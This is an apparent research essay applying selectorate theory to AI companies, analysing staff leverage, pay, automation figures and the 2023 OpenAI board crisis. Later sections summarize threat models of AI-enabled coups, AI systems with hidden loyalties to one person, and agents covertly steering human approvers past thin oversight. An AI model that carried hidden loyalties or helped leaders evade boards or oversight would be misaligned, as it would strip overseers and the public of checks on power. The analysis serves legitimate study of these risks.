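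The closest American parallel is a supplier, the chipmaker Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, co-founded the company but owns less than 4% of it and has no special votes, so the board can dismiss him. Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks later. It concluded that his return posed no risk to national security, citing input from the US government, and Trump claimed credit, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

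Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he apologized on 3 December for falling short of company standards. A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, but lawmakers signalled that they would continue their investigation.

Trump had an obvious interest in taking credit, and the directors may have wanted Huang back whatever the government thought, since few people could replace him. Saying that the government chose Nvidia's chief executive would therefore overstate its role. But Nvidia needs official permission to sell its best chips in China, so its board could hardly have brought him back if the government had called him a security risk. Although the government had no vote, the directors probably needed its approval during those two weeks as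 much as they needed each other's.

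## Staff pressure and staff replacement at AI companies, 2018 to 2026

Employees have far less hold-up power than a government. Apart from the OpenAI letter of November 2023, the best-known staff campaigns at AI companies have asked for changes in policy, not in who leads the company. These policy campaigns still give some idea of how much a company will concede to keep its staff.

### Four campaigns

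| Campaign | Demand | Who took part | How replaceable they were | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | Drop a Pentagon drone project and never build technology for war | More than 4,000 signers; about a dozen resigned | Most were replaceable one at a time, AI specialists less so | Google let the contract lapse and ruled out AI weapons until 2025 |
| Exit agreements, OpenAI, 2024 | Stop threatening the vested equity of people who leave | A handful of former employees | They had already left | OpenAI gave way within about a week |
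| Project Nimbus, Google, 2024 | End a cloud contract with the Israeli government | Dozens of protesters | Easily replaceable | Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI, 2026 | Refuse the terms that Anthropic had refused | More than 360 signers at first, about 900 later | Unclear, since many signed anonymously | Both companies made agreements with the defence department |

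Project Maven was a US defence department programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In early 2018 Google employees learned that the company was working on it, and more than 4,000 of them, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the work. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

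The contract was easy to give up because it was small, initially worth about $9 million according to press reports. If replacing an engineer costs $300,000 in recruitment and lost work (an invented figure), losing 31 people, fewer than 1% of the signers, would have cost Google more than $9 million. But according to internal emails, the work could grow to as much as $250 million a year, and more than 800 people would have had to quit for the cost of replacing them to exceed one year of that revenue.

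Nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature that the company needed to compete for sensitive government work, and managers postponed it. Other engineers could have built it, so the nine could delay the feature but not block it.

Google removed the passage on weapons from its AI principles in February 2025. The employees who signed the 2018 protest letter had won a promise but had no vote or contract to enforce it, and by 2025 Google had less reason to fear a walkout. It had announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, and several competitors were openly seeking military customers.

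The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements involved far fewer people. The company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, and threatened in its paperwork to take back the vested equity of those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Vox reported on the agreements on 17 May. Altman apologized the next day and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week the company was telling former employees that it would not enforce the promise.

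The former employees could no longer withdraw their labour, but the information they had was effective because it concerned everyone who still worked at OpenAI. A company that pays its staff largely in equity needs them to believe that the equity is theirs. Even an engineer with no opinion about AI safety or military contracts had a reason to object to the equity clause, and OpenAI lost very little by giving it up.

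In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for, among other things, a right to warn the public about risks from AI. This would have been a larger concession, because it would have let staff damage a company's reputation while still working there. California's 2025 frontier AI law gave some employees narrower protection when they report serious dangers to the authorities.

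By contrast, Google dismissed employees over protests against Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion that it and Amazon had won in 2021. On 16 April 2024, employees occupied offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 20 more within a week. The organizers said that some of them had only been standing nearby, while Google said that everyone it dismissed had been directly involved in disruption. The roughly 50 people dismissed were less than 0.03% of Alphabet's workforce. Even at $300,000 each, replacing them would have cost about $15 million, a small fraction of Google's share of the contract.

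The most recent campaign tried to coordinate companies as well as employees. In February 2026 the defence department demanded to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that kill without human oversight. By 27 February more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 OpenAI employees had signed the letter "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. They argued that the department was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in.

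The signers understood the problem sensibly, since a company that refuses alone hands the work to a competitor. But they could not bind their employers, and their letter did not threaten resignations. On the evening of the 27th, hours after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Altman announced an agreement with the department. OpenAI said the agreement contained the limits Anthropic had wanted. Critics thought the wording was much weaker, and OpenAI added language on surveillance within days. Google made its own agreement in April.

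OpenAI's staff may have helped to get those limits into writing, but Altman had already said that he shared them, so the letter's effect is impossible to isolate. Google may have lost staff over its decision later. State of AI's *The Great Unbundling of the AI Lab* (2026) cites an Axios report that people leaving Google DeepMind repeatedly brought up the Pentagon agreement in their exit interviews. They had no influence on the decision because they left one at a time, after it was made.

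Companies gave way when they had little to lose and held firm when a large contract or a powerful customer was at stake. The number of participants does not explain the results, since a handful of people won outright at OpenAI while about 900 got rather little two years later. Four cases cannot prove that the potential loss decided the outcome, because they also differed in tactics, publicity and the state of the job market.

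Signature lists are also a poor measure of how replaceable staff are, because they don't show whether the three people who understand a critical training system have signed. The most effective pressure may never become public. For example, a manager might drop a plan because two researchers she cannot spare objected in private. OpenAI's staff had a company ready to hire all of them in 2023, but none of the four groups did.

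A larger appeal in 2026 was addressed to the US government rather than to employers. According to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a slower pace in an essay that September. Anthropic employees who signed were therefore hardly defying him, and the statement provides little evidence of what staff could force an unwilling chief executive to do.

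### Pay offers and departures

Individual researchers have bargained far more successfully for themselves. In 2025 Meta began hiring for a new "superintelligence" group under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI. Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which Meta disputed. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer of about $125 million over four years and then accepted one of about $250 million.

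Such sums do not buy much loyalty. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license the technology of the chatbot company Character.AI, in a deal that also brought back Noam Shazeer, Character.AI's co-founder and a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Less than two years later Shazeer left for OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at Google DeepMind, went to Anthropic around the same time, and that several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left.

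Small AI companies also lose senior staff. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder in a year to leave Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati started after leaving OpenAI. Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, lost its chief executive to Meta.

Researchers told Axios that they also care about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. A chief executive hands out all of these, and they are scarcer than money because two teams cannot use the same chips at once. Chips are what Rajan and Zingales call a critical resource, and a researcher who gets a large share of them can do work that makes her valuable to every other company in the field.

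Some researchers believe that their bargaining power will shrink as AI systems take over more of the work, which gives them a reason to take what they can now. Someone who expects her skills to be worth a premium for only three more years should prefer $20 million today to $5 million a year for as long as the premium lasts. In the selectorate model, impatient supporters are expensive to keep. Promises of future pay are less likely to keep researchers who doubt that the company will still need them.

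Large offers suggest that companies consider some people very hard to replace, but an offer can exceed the old employer's loss from a departure. A rival may pay extra to keep a researcher away from its other competitors or to attract people who want to work with her. A company that survives a series of departures also learns that it can withstand them. OpenAI lost Sutskever, Murati and its chief research officer, Bob McGrew, in 2024, and remained one of the leading developers. Losing a whole team is more dangerous, because research depends on knowledge its members share and habits they have developed together.

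### The August 2026 changes at Google DeepMind

On 5 August 2026 Alphabet announced that Demis Hassabis was giving up the day-to-day leadership of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over operations and now reports to Sundar Pichai. The same day, Jeff Dean announced that he was leaving after 27 years. He and three other senior researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, left to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate scientific experiments.

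State of AI says Alphabet lost close to $200 billion in market value "because four researchers changed jobs". It cites Bloomberg for a fall in the shares of as much as 5.5% during the day and Reuters for a fall of 4% shortly after the news. Alphabet was worth about $4.6 trillion, so those falls equal roughly $250 billion and $185 billion. Both were measured during trading, so neither gives the loss at the close, and neither is adjusted for the movement of the wider market.

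The attribution to four people is much less well supported than the numbers. Investors learned on the same day that the laboratory was getting a new head. They also knew that Google had missed a June launch date for its flagship model, and that Shazeer, Jumper and others had already left. State of AI itself later acknowledges that cause and effect are unclear, since senior people leave companies that are falling behind but also leave healthy ones when they can easily raise money.

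A company's share price may fall after a resignation because investors think it has lost someone valuable, or because they suspect that the person who left knows something bad about its prospects. To rule out the second explanation, Graham, Kim and Leary used sudden deaths in their study of chief executives, since investors can't infer from a sudden death what the person thought of the company. Investors may infer a great deal about that from four voluntary departures.

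State of AI suggested that a strong Gemini 4 under Kavukcuoglu would count against the idea that a few researchers determine Google's fortunes. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index on 28 October, when only selected users had access to it. This is evidence that Google could finish a leading model without the people who left. It is weaker evidence that Google never needed them, because much of the work on Gemini 4 was done before August, and the models of 2027 and 2028 will be a better guide.

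Dean's group founded Discovery Loop instead of joining a rival. Alphabet invested in the company and agreed to supply its computing power for at least the first year. The founders could leave Google, but they need chips to run large experiments, so they will depend on their former employer during that time. Each side has hold-up power over the other, and after the departure Alphabet probably has more.

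### What the automation figures count

While companies were bidding for researchers, AI agents were taking over more of their work. The companies publish figures on this, but each measures something different. Most figures in the table come from *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the evaluation group Apollo Research. The task success rate comes from *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), and the Google DeepMind figure comes from *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026).

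| Company and date | Figure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | AI leads 26% of AI research and development, up from under 1% in February | Work in which agents do most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve | Whether the work could go ahead without those people |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged | Who wrote the code | Who decided what to write, and who checked it |
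| OpenAI, November 2026 | 5.7 agent workdays per human workday | Agents' running time, in eight-hour days | How much useful work they did in that time |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided | Success without human help | How much the remaining tasks matter |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | About 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute | Whether a person was involved at all | How much that person did |

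Anthropic's 26% figure is based on a six-level scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "AI leads" is the second-highest level. At the next level down, "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and join the pieces together. More than 90% of Anthropic's work is at "AI collaborates" or above, and none of the work it measured had reached full autonomy. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figures as a snapshot, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

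OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 is easier to misread. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave the ratio as 3.1 in mid-August, up from below one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 workdays means 24.8 hours of running time, summed over every agent a researcher starts and every helper those agents start. By the same arithmetic, 5.7 means 45.6 hours. Ten agents that each spend an hour failing at the same problem add ten hours to the total, and a new model that does the same job in half the time would lower the figure.

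Success rates come closer to measuring what agents can do, and they vary widely by type of work. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. In the six months to July, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

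Agents write over 90% of the code at Anthropic, while people are involved in 88% of the changes at Google DeepMind. These figures are compatible because a change that an agent writes on an engineer's instructions counts as AI work in the first measure and as human involvement in the second. Google DeepMind's own AI also wrote most of the company's production code.

AI agents can increase output without speeding up progress. Google DeepMind reported in October that automation had not significantly sped up its research, though Kavukcuoglu told an interviewer in November that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. At Anthropic, the evaluation group METR found that models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the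 current acceleration to AI assistance, but its estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Why a share of the work is not a measure of who is essential

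The share of work led by AI can rise without anyone losing a task. Suppose a research group does 100 units of work, all led by people, and then gives its AI agents 35 units of extra experiments that nobody would have had time for. AI now leads 35 of the 135 units, or 26%, and the people are doing everything they did before. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, similarly objects that such figures don't account for how having AI changes what work a company does.

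Automation can even make the remaining people more important for a time. If a project needs 100 days of sequential work and agents learn to do 90 of those days' work in one day, the project then takes 11 days, ten of which are human work. Agents do 90% of the original work, but a person who is slow or absent now holds up almost the whole project. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks in this way.

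The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, and Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as saying that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company in this position has a strong reason to automate review as well, so reviewers may not remain important.

If many people can clear a bottleneck, no individual gains much power from it, as with the interchangeable engineers in Stole and Zwiebel's model. To identify who is essential, a company would need to know how much output it would lose without a particular person or group and how long it would take to make up the loss, but none of the published figures measures either.

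The most direct evidence of replacement is a minor item in OpenAI's September report. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. People also asked fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and apparently did not take them to another channel run by people. Agents were replacing one kind of help that colleagues used to give, but the team that stopped its sessions moved on to improving other systems, so its members kept their jobs.

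*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes more than a dozen measures because no single one is adequate. Two of them, the number of researchers and how they divide their time, would help show whether AI is replacing staff. If a company's research sped up while its headcount fell, that would be better evidence of replacement than a rising share of work done by agents. It still would not identify key employees, since a company could dismiss half its researchers and depend more than ever on the rest. It would be more revealing to see how a team's results change when its senior members are on leave and the agents keep running.

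Spending on computing is consistent with the staffing evidence and just as ambiguous. By August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day through agents, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the heaviest-using tenth were each using more than $7,000. At $7,000 a day, one researcher's computing would cost $1.75 million over a year of 250 working days. A company might spend that much because the agents replace several of the researcher's colleagues, which weakens those colleagues' bargaining power, or because they make an already valuable researcher more productive, which strengthens hers.

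### Who still decides

Pistillo and colleagues divide the work of AI research into execution, review and decisions, and find that companies have automated decisions the least. People still set the general direction of research, and senior staff and committees still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a tiny part of agents' output between January and August 2026.

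At the "AI leads" level, people still approve the results, and the body of the report states that the major decisions remain under human control. The report's summary blurs this by citing the rise to 26% as meaning that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. The body says only that agents may soon take over the major decisions, and it notes some early signs. In one Anthropic project, for example, agents designed every experiment and people did little except choose the direction.

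Automation of review is much further along. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week as possibly harmful, and people examine about 50 of them after other AI systems have filtered and summarized the rest. This figure covers only the search for misbehaviour, and engineers may read far more of the agents' code in their ordinary work. Still, a small team can examine 50 cases a week, however many agents the company runs.

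Human approval can also mean less than it appears to. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which participants' AI agents had secretly been told to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence was smaller than 86% suggests. But a manager who reads only an agent's summary of a safety test has little basis for disagreeing with it. She is formally hard to replace because the rules require her signature, but the company may think it no longer needs the engineers who could have told her that the summary was wrong.

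## What the theory predicts when AI agents replace staff

A chief executive whose company runs mostly on AI agents needs the cooperation of fewer people. How much safer that makes her depends on how easily she could replace the people she still needs.

### The price of keeping staff

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith count only the people who choose a company's leader. To apply their model to key employees, one has to treat hold-up power as if it were membership of the winning coalition. W is then the number of employees the company cannot work without, and S is the number of people who could do those jobs. This stretches the theory, so the results are an illustration and not an estimate of what any company pays. The simplified formula for the leader's yearly payout is the same as before:

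m = (1 − d)R / (1 − dW/S)

Suppose a company has 770 employees, as OpenAI did in November 2023, and its chief executive has $1 billion a year to hand out, which is an invented figure. With d at 0.9, the formula gives these results:

| Whom the company needs | W/S | Share of R paid out | Per essential person, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 of its 770 staff | 91% | 55% | $0.79 million |
| 700 people from a pool of 7,000 | 10% | 11% | $0.16 million |
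| Any 50 of its 770 staff | 6.5% | 11% | $2.1 million |
| 50 of the only 55 people qualified | 91% | 55% | $11 million |

If agents take over so much work that any 50 of the 770 employees could do the rest, the leader's bill falls from 55% of R to about 11%. Each of the 50 gets about 2.7 times as much as before, because far fewer people share the money. But if only 55 people are qualified for those 50 jobs, the bill stays at 55% of R even though the company has cut its essential staff by 93%, and each essential person gets 14 times as much as before.

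Replaceability therefore matters more than headcount. The ratio W/S determines the total payout, and the number of people only determines how many ways they split it. A company that needs 700 people from a pool of 7,000 pays out about the same share as one that needs 50 from a pool of 770.

In a vote, a leader could stop a rival who needs the support of 700 of 770 people by keeping 71 of them on her side. Keeping 71 employees loyal would deny the rival a working company, but it would leave the leader without one too. The 55% is therefore more realistic for staff than for voters, as long as the company needs nearly all its staff.

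The calculation also shows that high pay reveals little about how much a leader depends on her staff. Meta's reported offer of $250 million over four years to one researcher is consistent with both a company that needs any 50 of 770 people and one that needs 50 of 55, since pay per essential person rises in both. To learn whether the leader's dependence has grown, one would have to compare total staff pay with the money the company has available.

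### Why pay might rise first

Staff who expect agents to replace them may become more expensive before they become cheaper. Suppose each essential person believes there is a 20% chance every year that agents will take over her job, whoever is in charge. A dollar next year is then worth only 72 cents to her now (0.9 × 0.8), which makes a rival's generous first-year offer more tempting. For the company that needs any 50 of 770, the payout rises from 11% of R to 29%, or $5.9 million each.

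The leader would save money if she could promise to keep these people on. In selectorate theory, such a promise is believable because she likes them, but her liking protects them less if an AI agent can do their work at a fraction of the cost.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google and Meta had offered AI researchers large stock packages that vest unusually fast and can sometimes become cash within months. These packages are weak evidence that researchers fear replacement. People who put little value on later years would want them, but so would researchers with competing offers from companies about to go public.

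Automation could also divide the staff. *Building blocks of politics*, an online overview of selectorate theory, explains that members of a small coalition gain when it shrinks, provided they stay in it. In the example, the 50 people who remain essential go from $0.79 million to $2.1 million a year. But if all 700 had an equal chance of being among them, each could expect only about $0.15 million on average. Most employees should therefore oppose the change, while those confident of staying should welcome it. The latter probably include the senior researchers whose signatures would make a protest letter worth worrying about.

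### Four predictions

The theory and the economists' work on key employees together suggest four changes as agents replace staff:

| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff letters lose force | Companies refuse demands that they used to grant at a similar cost | A highly automated company makes an expensive concession to staff it could replace |
| Rewards concentrate on fewer people | A small group gets a growing share of pay and stock | Typical pay rises as fast as top pay |
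| Formal control decides more disputes | A board or owner overrules most of the staff and keeps the company running | Staff without votes defeat the people who have them, although agents do most of the work |
| Hold-up power shifts to suppliers, investors and governments | Funding, computing power or permits start to depend on who runs the company | Companies change suppliers easily, and outsiders stay out of disputes over leadership |

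Counting letters from staff would not test the first prediction, because staff might write fewer if they were content or had given up. A test would also have to compare demands that are similarly hard for companies to meet, since companies have often given in to easy ones. Some staff had little leverage to lose. Brookings' *Researchers united* points out that when people resign from AI companies over the companies' direction, others take their place, often with similar ideas.

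Higher productivity could also explain concentrated pay. A researcher who directs hundreds of agents may produce more than she used to, and a company might pay her more for that reason rather than to keep its leader in office. The timing of grants could help distinguish the two explanations. If the largest grants come during a leadership dispute rather than after a successful project, the chief executive is probably buying support.

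Boards and controlling owners usually win disputes with their employees, with or without AI agents, so another win would be only weak evidence for the third prediction. A defeat like the OpenAI board's in 2023 would be much more informative, but there may be only a handful of such disputes in a decade.

For the fourth, it is not enough that outsiders have power. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, but it could have done the same to a company with no agents. Changes in contracts would be better evidence. Investment funds commonly have "key person" clauses, which let investors stop putting in money if a named manager leaves. If cloud suppliers and lenders began to demand similar terms from AI companies, they would be using their control of resources to gain a say over who leads.

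*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a mathematical study of bargaining between people and increasingly capable AI, gives some theoretical support for the shift towards suppliers. In one result, a small group controls what the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. That group stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if nobody has aligned the AI with human interests. By then, most other people can already be worse off, although people are better off on average. The paper is about bargaining with AI rather than with a chief executive, but chips are valuable to both for the same reason. Engineers lose bargaining power once a machine can do their work, while chip suppliers keep theirs because the machine still needs chips.

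These tests mean little until agents can replace people, and the companies' published automation figures do not measure whether they can. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Fortune (2026), so a successful staff campaign in 2027 would not refute the forecast. But the forecast's supporters could make the same excuse forever, so they should say in advance what counts as replacement. One reasonable threshold would be that a company's research continues at nearly its normal pace for a month while most of its researchers are away.

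### November 2023 with fewer essential staff

During the crisis at OpenAI, Mira Murati posted that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a view that Fortune described as widely held inside the company. Suppose OpenAI had needed only 50 of its staff, to supervise its AI agents, when the four directors dismissed Sam Altman and about 750 of the 770 employees threatened to leave.

If OpenAI had needed 700 of its 770 employees, the departure of 71 would have stopped its work. If it had needed only 50, no matter which, 721 would have had to leave. Even with 750 signatures on the letter, the directors could have kept the company running if the 20 employees who didn't sign had stayed and 30 of the signers had been bluffing. A threat that depends on almost everyone keeping their word is weak, especially when some of the signers would rather not move to Microsoft.

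The directors would also have had fewer people to win over. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes Naunihal Singh's argument in the book *Seizing Power* that military coups succeed when soldiers expect them to, because nobody wants to fight on the losing side. Plotters sometimes gather the senior officers, announce that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait for objections.

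At OpenAI, the letter led people to expect that Altman would return. If the directors had needed to persuade only 50 people, they might have created the opposite expectation by Friday evening, though Altman and Greg Brockman could have phoned the same 50.

Microsoft's job offer, which helped to change Helen Toner's mind, would also have mattered less. If agents had done most of the building, OpenAI would have kept its models, its code and most of its workforce even after its human staff left. The investors pulling out of the share sale would have had less reason to think the company was about to become worthless.

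The board might then have won.

The board could still have lost in two ways. First, if the work had required 50 people and only 55 were qualified, six departures would have stopped it. Three senior researchers resigned on the first day, so Altman's supporters could have won before anyone had drafted a letter. Second, Microsoft could have turned off its servers, which would have stopped a company that ran on agents. In the real crisis, Microsoft's power came largely from its offer to the staff. Turning off the servers would have damaged Microsoft's own products, but it could have slowed deliveries or imposed worse terms instead.

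If AI agents had already replaced OpenAI's staff when the board fired Sam Altman, the directors would have been in a stronger position and Altman in a weaker one. The directors had the legal right to decide who ran the company, and therefore who instructed its agents, while Altman was protected by people who were willing to leave with him. Automation strengthens whoever holds formal control, who may not be the chief executive. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and also holds formal control, so he would gain power. At Alphabet, the founders could more easily replace a hired chief executive like Sundar Pichai.

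So a chief executive without a majority of the votes has a selfish reason to keep loyal staff essential. Altman doesn't appear to be acting on it, since OpenAI is pushing hard to automate its research. He may think another attempt to remove him is unlikely. Or he may be automating to keep up with competitors, which fits poorly with a theory in which leaders put staying in office first, although a chief executive whose company falls behind could also lose his job.

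### Leaders who need nobody's cooperation

The best-known version of the wider argument concerns governments and appears in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. The report starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going, and that any of these people can refuse. A leader has to earn and keep the allegiance of human staff, but might be able to build an AI workforce that obeys only her.

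Inside an AI company, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The company builds systems that can do the work of its senior engineers, and managers decide whose instructions those systems follow.
2. The engineers leave or move to less important work. Many employees can now use the company's strongest models before the public can, but after this step perhaps only a few executives have access.
3. The people who might have refused an order, or told the board or a journalist about it, are no longer there.
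4. The leader can use the systems to gain power over the company and eventually outside it.

The report also warns that AI systems could have hidden loyalties to one person that outsiders would struggle to detect.

On AXRP, Davidson gave an example from Ghana that resembles what happened at OpenAI. After a military coup, so many parts of society were unhappy with how the soldiers governed that the soldiers returned power to a more democratic government. They had the guns, much as OpenAI's directors had the votes, but the country could not function well without everyone else. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people whose cooperation the soldiers needed.

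Forethought adds that a successful coup leader could go on to replace even his closest allies with AI. Selectorate theory suggests that anyone whose help he needs at the start should see this coming. A rival's promise of a permanent place is already hard for his helpers to believe, and it is harder to believe if he is known to have a cheaper and more obedient substitute for them. This protects an incumbent only while a challenger needs human helpers, and it doesn't protect against an incumbent who already controls the agents.

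In April 2025, Forethought acknowledged that all of this would require far more capable AI than existed then. Models have improved a great deal since, but no frontier AI company is known to have replaced its entire research staff with AI.

People at the AI companies have also made this argument. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that automated research could severely erode the checks on power within companies, states and branches of government. Their co-authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who was one of the three senior researchers to resign on the day of Altman's dismissal. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the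 leading companies currently employ thousands.

They think that automating important functions of the state could reduce the "human buy-in" that someone needs to seize power. They also argue that checks work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. This is a separate problem, because a chief executive might keep her whole staff and still have far better AI than her directors, which she could use to mislead them, outmanoeuvre them or win over the ones she needs.

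This second argument conflicts with the prediction that formal control will decide more disputes. Votes are of limited use to directors who cannot tell what the company is doing, and directors already get most of their information from management. OpenAI's board relied heavily on complaints from Murati and other senior people when it decided to dismiss its chief executive in 2023. If there are fewer such people, a board will be able to dismiss a chief executive more easily, but it will be less likely to find out when it should.

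OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* makes a similar argument about states. It says that power has always depended on the cooperation of many people but may soon stop depending on it, because governments could replace soldiers and police with autonomous systems and collect their revenue from data centres.

Few of these authors use selectorate theory. *On selectorate theory and the narrowing window*, a short forum post, explicitly applies it to predict that as AI reduces the number of people a winning coalition needs, political systems will favour smaller groups and exclude more people. The post concerns states and offers no evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, cites Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and their colleagues in its discussion of the concentration of power. Forethought's long list of references includes the political scientists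 Singh and Milan Svolik, but nothing by Bueno de Mesquita. None of these works uses the theory to explain who runs an AI company.

Selectorate theory would add to arguments about dependence, which usually consider how many people a leader needs and pay less attention to how many could replace them. A leader who goes from needing 700 of 770 people to needing 50 of 55 gains no freedom under the theory, because the proportion is the same. Davidson and his co-authors could fairly reply that they are writing about AI that surpasses the top experts, which would leave nobody irreplaceable. The proportion matters most before then, when agents can do much of the work but not all of it.

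### Objections to the forecast

Competition between companies might preserve the staff's bargaining power. The simplified formula assumes that an employee whom a new leader excludes gets nothing, but she may have an offer from another company. If that offer is worth b a year, the leader has to pay each essential person

g = [(1 − d)R/W + d(1 − W/S)b] / (1 − dW/S)

In the company whose leader needs any 50 of 770 people, an outside offer of $5 million a year raises each supporter's pay from $2.1 million to $6.6 million, and the total from 11% of R to 33%. Each extra dollar of the outside offer costs the leader another 89 cents per supporter. Outside offers can therefore undo much of what she gained by making her staff replaceable.

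Competitors make offers to a company's staff only while they still need people. The leading AI companies are automating the same kinds of work at about the same time, so these offers are likely to decline just as each company needs its own staff less. Forethought also expects competition to speed up automation, because a company that keeps people on for oversight may fall behind one that does not.

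The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours makes a broader case for competition in *Extreme power concentration*. If several companies keep selling good models, customers will have access to similar abilities and no single developer will get too far ahead. Competition would limit what a chief executive could do to the rest of the world, but it would do less to help anyone remove her, since a founder with most of the votes can stay in charge of a badly managed company for a long time.

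Staff shareholdings are a weaker safeguard than they look. Employees who own a lot of stock keep what has vested even if agents take their jobs, but at most of the leading companies their shares carry few votes. An engineer with $10 million of vested shares also has less reason to resist being replaced by something cheaper, because the change may make her richer. *Machine organizations*, a forum post from September 2026, observes that OpenAI's employees and investors have mostly the same incentives because they hold the same sort of equity. In 2023 that gave staff a reason to defend the company's value by threatening to leave, but in a dispute over automation it might encourage them to stay quiet.

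A more serious objection is that a few people may remain essential for a long time. Chan, Winter and colleagues say there are no good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow the rest. GPT-6, for example, failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If the remaining experts are as scarce as the 50 in 55, automation will not make the leader any less dependent on them.

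The number 50 may even be too high. The theory treats every member of a coalition as equally important, as the comments on *Building blocks of politics* discuss. In a research group, one admired director might take 20 colleagues with her if she leaves, so the leader may really depend on only three or four people. The leader can work to reduce that dependence, much as a company in Stole and Zwiebel's model gains from cross-training its engineers. Every time an expert corrects an agent's work, the company gets a record of how she does her job. But an expert who understands this may be careful about what she teaches the agent.

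People can also be essential as a group but have little power individually. *Machine organizations* describes a hypothetical OpenAI that has replaced its researchers, its sales staff and Altman himself but still employs data-centre technicians. It would need the technicians every day but could hire others in their place, so they would be closer to the 700 people from a pool of 7,000 than to the 50 from a pool of 55.

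AI systems might refuse improper orders. Forethought wants companies to train them to obey the law and to refuse to help executives escape oversight by boards or shareholders. If that worked, a leader could not bribe or frighten her AI workforce into helping her break the rules, as she might with human employees.

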